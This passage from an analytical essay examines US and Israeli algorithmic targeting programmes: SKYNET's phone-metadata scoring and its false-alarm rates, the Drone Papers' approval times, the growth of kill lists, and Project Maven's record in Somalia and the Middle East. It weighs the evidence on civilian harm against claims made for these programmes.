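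That claim fits the United States better than Israel. Shaw traces the prominence of targeted killing to Israel's use of it against suspected Palestinian terrorists in 2000, and The New York Times reports that Washington routinely condemned such killings before September 2001. So Israel was killing suspects about a decade before the NCTC began work on the matrix, and it did not need an American example to start.

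## What the evidence shows about software, human review and growing lists

In June 2012, while the NCTC was still developing the matrix, the National Security Agency was testing software that scored people much as Lavender reportedly does. The programme, SKYNET, looked for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Edward Snowden leaked the agency's slides about it, which appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015).

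### SKYNET and its errors

The analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers and looked for "different people using phones in similar ways". They had metadata from about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left that country or Afghanistan. From this they calculated 80 features of each phone's use, covering travel, calling habits and contacts. The Intercept (2015) described a second presentation, which listed behaviour the software treated as suspicious, such as swapping SIM cards too often, taking only incoming calls and making overnight trips.

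A random forest worked best. It builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their answers into a score. To test it, the analysts hid each of the seven couriers in turn, trained the software on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They used 100,000 random phones that they assumed belonged to innocent people. With the threshold set to find half the couriers, the software also flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

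They then added more training examples, taken from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or eight phones in 100,000. But they had kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the software was partly learning the analysts' idea of how a courier travels. The test also included only seven couriers, so finding one more or one fewer changes the success rate by 14 percentage points.

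Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, warned that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested the software on profiles already used to train it, according to Jennifer Gibson's *Death by Data* in E-International Relations. The slides describe hiding each courier from the software before testing, so this criticism may not apply to the original seven. Ball also complained that the agency had very few known cases to learn from, and he is plainly right about that.

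Even a very low error rate produces many mistakes in a large population. The NSA was scoring 55 million phones, and an error rate of 0.008 per cent would wrongly flag 4,400 of them. Gibson's total of 15,000 is correct only if the rate is applied to roughly 190 million people, about the whole population of Pakistan. She also leaves out "per cent", and a rate of 0.008 would mean about 1.5 million people wrongly flagged.

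If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and the software found half of them but also flagged 15,200 innocent people, about 3 per cent of those flagged would be couriers. If it flagged 4,400 innocent people instead, the share would be about 10 per cent. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. If there were 100 couriers, the shares would fall to about 0.3 and 1 per cent.

This also explains why SKYNET's error rate can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent reported for Lavender. SKYNET's rate is the share of innocent people's phones that it flagged, while Lavender's is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. If some 3,700 of Lavender's 37,000 names were wrong, it had flagged about 0.16 per cent of the people in Gaza who weren't militants, 20 times SKYNET's rate. Lavender's list would still have been far more accurate than SKYNET's, because members of Hamas were much more common in Gaza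 than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

The NSA's most awkward result was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily highest overall. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he "absolutely" denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, so he may well have travelled like a courier, and the metadata did not record the reasons for his journeys.

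Zaidan's case is a weaker example of software putting an innocent man on a list, because the slide also gives his number in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a US watchlist. As The Intercept pointed out, this suggests the government already had a file on him before SKYNET scored him.

The analysts found other results more encouraging. Six of the 100 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, compared with the 0.13 expected by chance. In the top 500, the number was 21. But someone under surveillance isn't necessarily a courier, and the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist".

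No public evidence shows that SKYNET supplied names for the matrix or led to a strike. The analysts called their findings preliminary, and Gibson acknowledges that it is not known whether the United States ever used the programme for lethal action. The CIA had located bin Laden by tracking a courier, so killing couriers would also have made little sense if the aim was to find their leaders.

Still, SKYNET is a much closer technical forerunner of Lavender than the matrix is. Both SKYNET and Lavender learned from known members of a group and then scored a large population for resemblance to them. The SKYNET slides contain no rule for turning a high score into permission to kill.

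Metadata did help the United States kill people, as Hayden said, but there is better evidence that it helped locate targets than that it helped choose them. The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015) is the full leaked Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia that CBS News summarised. It found that signals intelligence, which includes intercepted calls and phone locations, led to two-thirds of the successful searches for top targets. Gibson quotes a drone operator on the danger: "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones". Even if officials approved the right name, the military could therefore kill someone else who was carrying the phone.

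### How long people took to review a name

The Pentagon study is also the best evidence on the speed of human review. The Intercept published it in October 2015 with other secret documents, which it called the Drone Papers. In Yemen and Somalia, analysts from a JSOC task force summarised the case against a suspect on a "baseball card". The card went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs, the defence secretary and the National Security Council's committees to the president. The president took 58 days on average to approve a target, and forces then had 60 days to strike.

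Klein (2015), in the Lawfare article *A Response to the “Drone Papers”*, found the same slides reassuring. He noted that approvals took 79 days on average, or 58 only when the study excluded the longest case. The fastest took 27 days, and officials turned down four of the 24 proposals. Klein also pointed out that this was an internal assessment for operators who found the process an obstacle, so its writers had no reason to exaggerate the rigour of the process for the public. That makes it better evidence than the anonymous praise for Brennan in 2012.

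Klein overstates the president's role by writing that he approved each individual operation. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* interprets the slide as showing that Obama approved each target but not each strike, which needed the consent of the regional command, the ambassador and the CIA's station chief. The distinction matters because a target could stay approved for weeks while the circumstances around him changed. A former special operations officer said analysts had to build the case again if the 60 days ran out. The deadline forced a new review, but it could also create pressure to strike before it passed.

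Lavender's reported 20 seconds per name looks indefensible beside 58 days partly because the two figures measure different things. An officer reportedly spent those 20 seconds looking at the target, whereas the 58 days include the time a file spent waiting for someone to read it. Nobody has published how many minutes Obama or his advisers gave to each name.

The rejections are a fairer comparison. American officials rejected one in six proposals, so their review sometimes changed the outcome. In Gaza, according to Abraham, officers could adopt the names Lavender generated without comparable review.

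The American process could not have handled a list as long as Lavender's. If the 24 proposals came from the 18 months of operations that the study covered, officials considered about 16 a year, and at that rate 37,000 names would have taken about 2,300 years. An army that wants a list that long has to give up this kind of review, whether or not it uses software to write the list.

Careful review of names did not keep the number of deaths low, either. At the end of June 2012, JSOC had 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. US attacks in Yemen killed at least 293 people, including 55 civilians, over 2011 and 2012, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures cited by The Intercept. Some of these attacks were CIA strikes, and some were probably signature strikes, so not all the deaths resulted from JSOC's list. But JSOC also killed bystanders while hunting people on its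 list. In April 2012, it failed to kill one man it was targeting and killed two others, whom the study recorded as "enemies".

The figures from Afghanistan are worse. In Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in the north-east of the country, air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom only 35 were the intended targets. Over one five-month period, nearly 90 per cent of those killed were not the intended targets. That figure may be the source of Benjamin and Davies's claim about Pakistan, although people who were not the intended targets were not necessarily innocent civilians. The military labelled unidentified dead men as enemies unless evidence later emerged to clear them, so its records can't show how many were civilians.

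The study also bears on Chesney's view of the matrix as a tool for weighing alternatives to killing. Captures made up only 25 per cent of operations in the Horn of Africa, and foreign forces apparently carried out all of them. The Intercept noted that the slide on approvals did not mention considering capture. Officials may have considered it earlier, while building the case, but if they were already using the matrix to find alternatives in 2011 and 2012, it helped little.

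### Short kill lists and long watchlists

Weber's theory that databases push governments towards ever more suspects fits watchlists well. TIDE alone held more than a million names by 2015. Adding someone to a watchlist takes little effort, and an official who leaves a name off may be blamed for an attack.

The kill lists of 2012 do not fit the theory. Officials told Miller that the Pakistan list had shrunk from as many as two dozen al-Qaeda targets to fewer than ten, and their count for Yemen was close to the 16 in the Pentagon study. Even if the CIA and JSOC lists had not overlapped, together they would have been tiny compared with TIDE. Officials could add only a limited number of names because each one required months of intelligence work, a place in the queue for approval and scarce drones to follow the man.

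The lists kept refilling. General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, the head of Pakistan's military, once demanded to know how the United States could still be working through a "top 20" list after hundreds of drone strikes. One answer is that a top 20 is a ranking, so when the CIA kills someone on it, the next person moves up. The list ends only when officials decide that the people left on it are not worth killing.

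The lists changed length as officials adjusted the criteria, and officials admitted to Miller that the people on them had become less important. One former official doubted that the man then ranked fourth matched the man ranked fourth seven years earlier, but added that this "doesn't mean he's not dangerous". In Yemen, officials did not expect the list to drop below ten soon, despite 36 US air strikes that year. Weber is right that the killing could sustain itself, but in this case officials kept it going by changing the criteria.

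Counting the names on a list also misses much of the growth in targeting. DeYoung reported in her companion article that strikes in Pakistan rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010 and increasingly hit what Pakistani officials called "foot soldiers". By 2012 the CIA was aiming many of its strikes there at the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group, rather than al-Qaeda. The al-Qaeda list could therefore shrink while the agency found other targets.

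Lavender reportedly removed the limit that had kept kill lists short. Once software could propose a target with almost no effort and an officer could accept it in seconds, a kill list could grow like a watchlist. This supports a narrower version of Weber's argument, that a kill list can grow when each name takes little effort to find and approve, though not simply because the names are stored in a database.

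### Project Maven in Somalia

A direct link from the matrix to military AI would most likely appear in American practice. In December 2017 the Pentagon's main targeting programme, Project Maven, reached Somalia, where US special forces had been hunting named members of al-Shabaab for years. But its early software used computer vision to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, rather than rating the population for membership of a group.

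Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the conflict monitor Airwars, examined whether civilian harm changed after Maven arrived. He compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after, taking the date from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

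| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

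It is unclear whether Maven made strikes more frequent or deadlier. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules protecting civilians, and his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced both effects. The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without it. He acknowledged that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role was "nigh impossible".

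Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The later period therefore includes a change in who collected the data, and some of the difference could come from better recording.

The study is more useful against the claim that AI made strikes safer. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the Intercept version of his article, Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that it did. Palantir, which replaced Google as the project's main technology partner, told him that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they can't disprove it, because the toll might have been higher without Maven.

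According to Manson, the first object-detection models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent accurate. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven did influence who was attacked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. Shabibi gives no indication that anyone knew who was in the vehicle, which makes the attack more like a signature strike than a strike on a listed person.

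None of this shows that Maven was derived from the disposition matrix. The same special operations forces used kill lists and later Maven, so habits could have carried over, but there is no public evidence that the NCTC's database supplied Maven with code, data or a design. Drone footage is a more plausible link. The 2013 Pentagon study called for more aircraft and better video to follow targets, and Maven later automated the work of watching such video.

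### Maven's targets in Iraq, Syria and Iran

By 2024 Maven had grown from a tool for watching footage into a platform that combined drone video, radar, satellite images and text. That February the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The targets were sites rather than named people, and Airwars reports that they included command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities. People still died in the strikes. An investigation with Airwars, described in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian known to have died in strikes that the military acknowledged planning with AI.

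The clearest example from the 2026 Iran war, the attack on the school in Minab, was also aimed at a place rather than a named person. According to Baker, the military used Maven to process the outdated entry for the building. This is evidence that software sped up attacks on places, but it doesn't show that Maven scored Iranians or chose names for a kill list.

The closest parallel with the matrix is the danger of old information. If a suspect's location in the matrix was out of date, as the Minab entry was, the US could have sent a drone or an arrest team to the wrong place.
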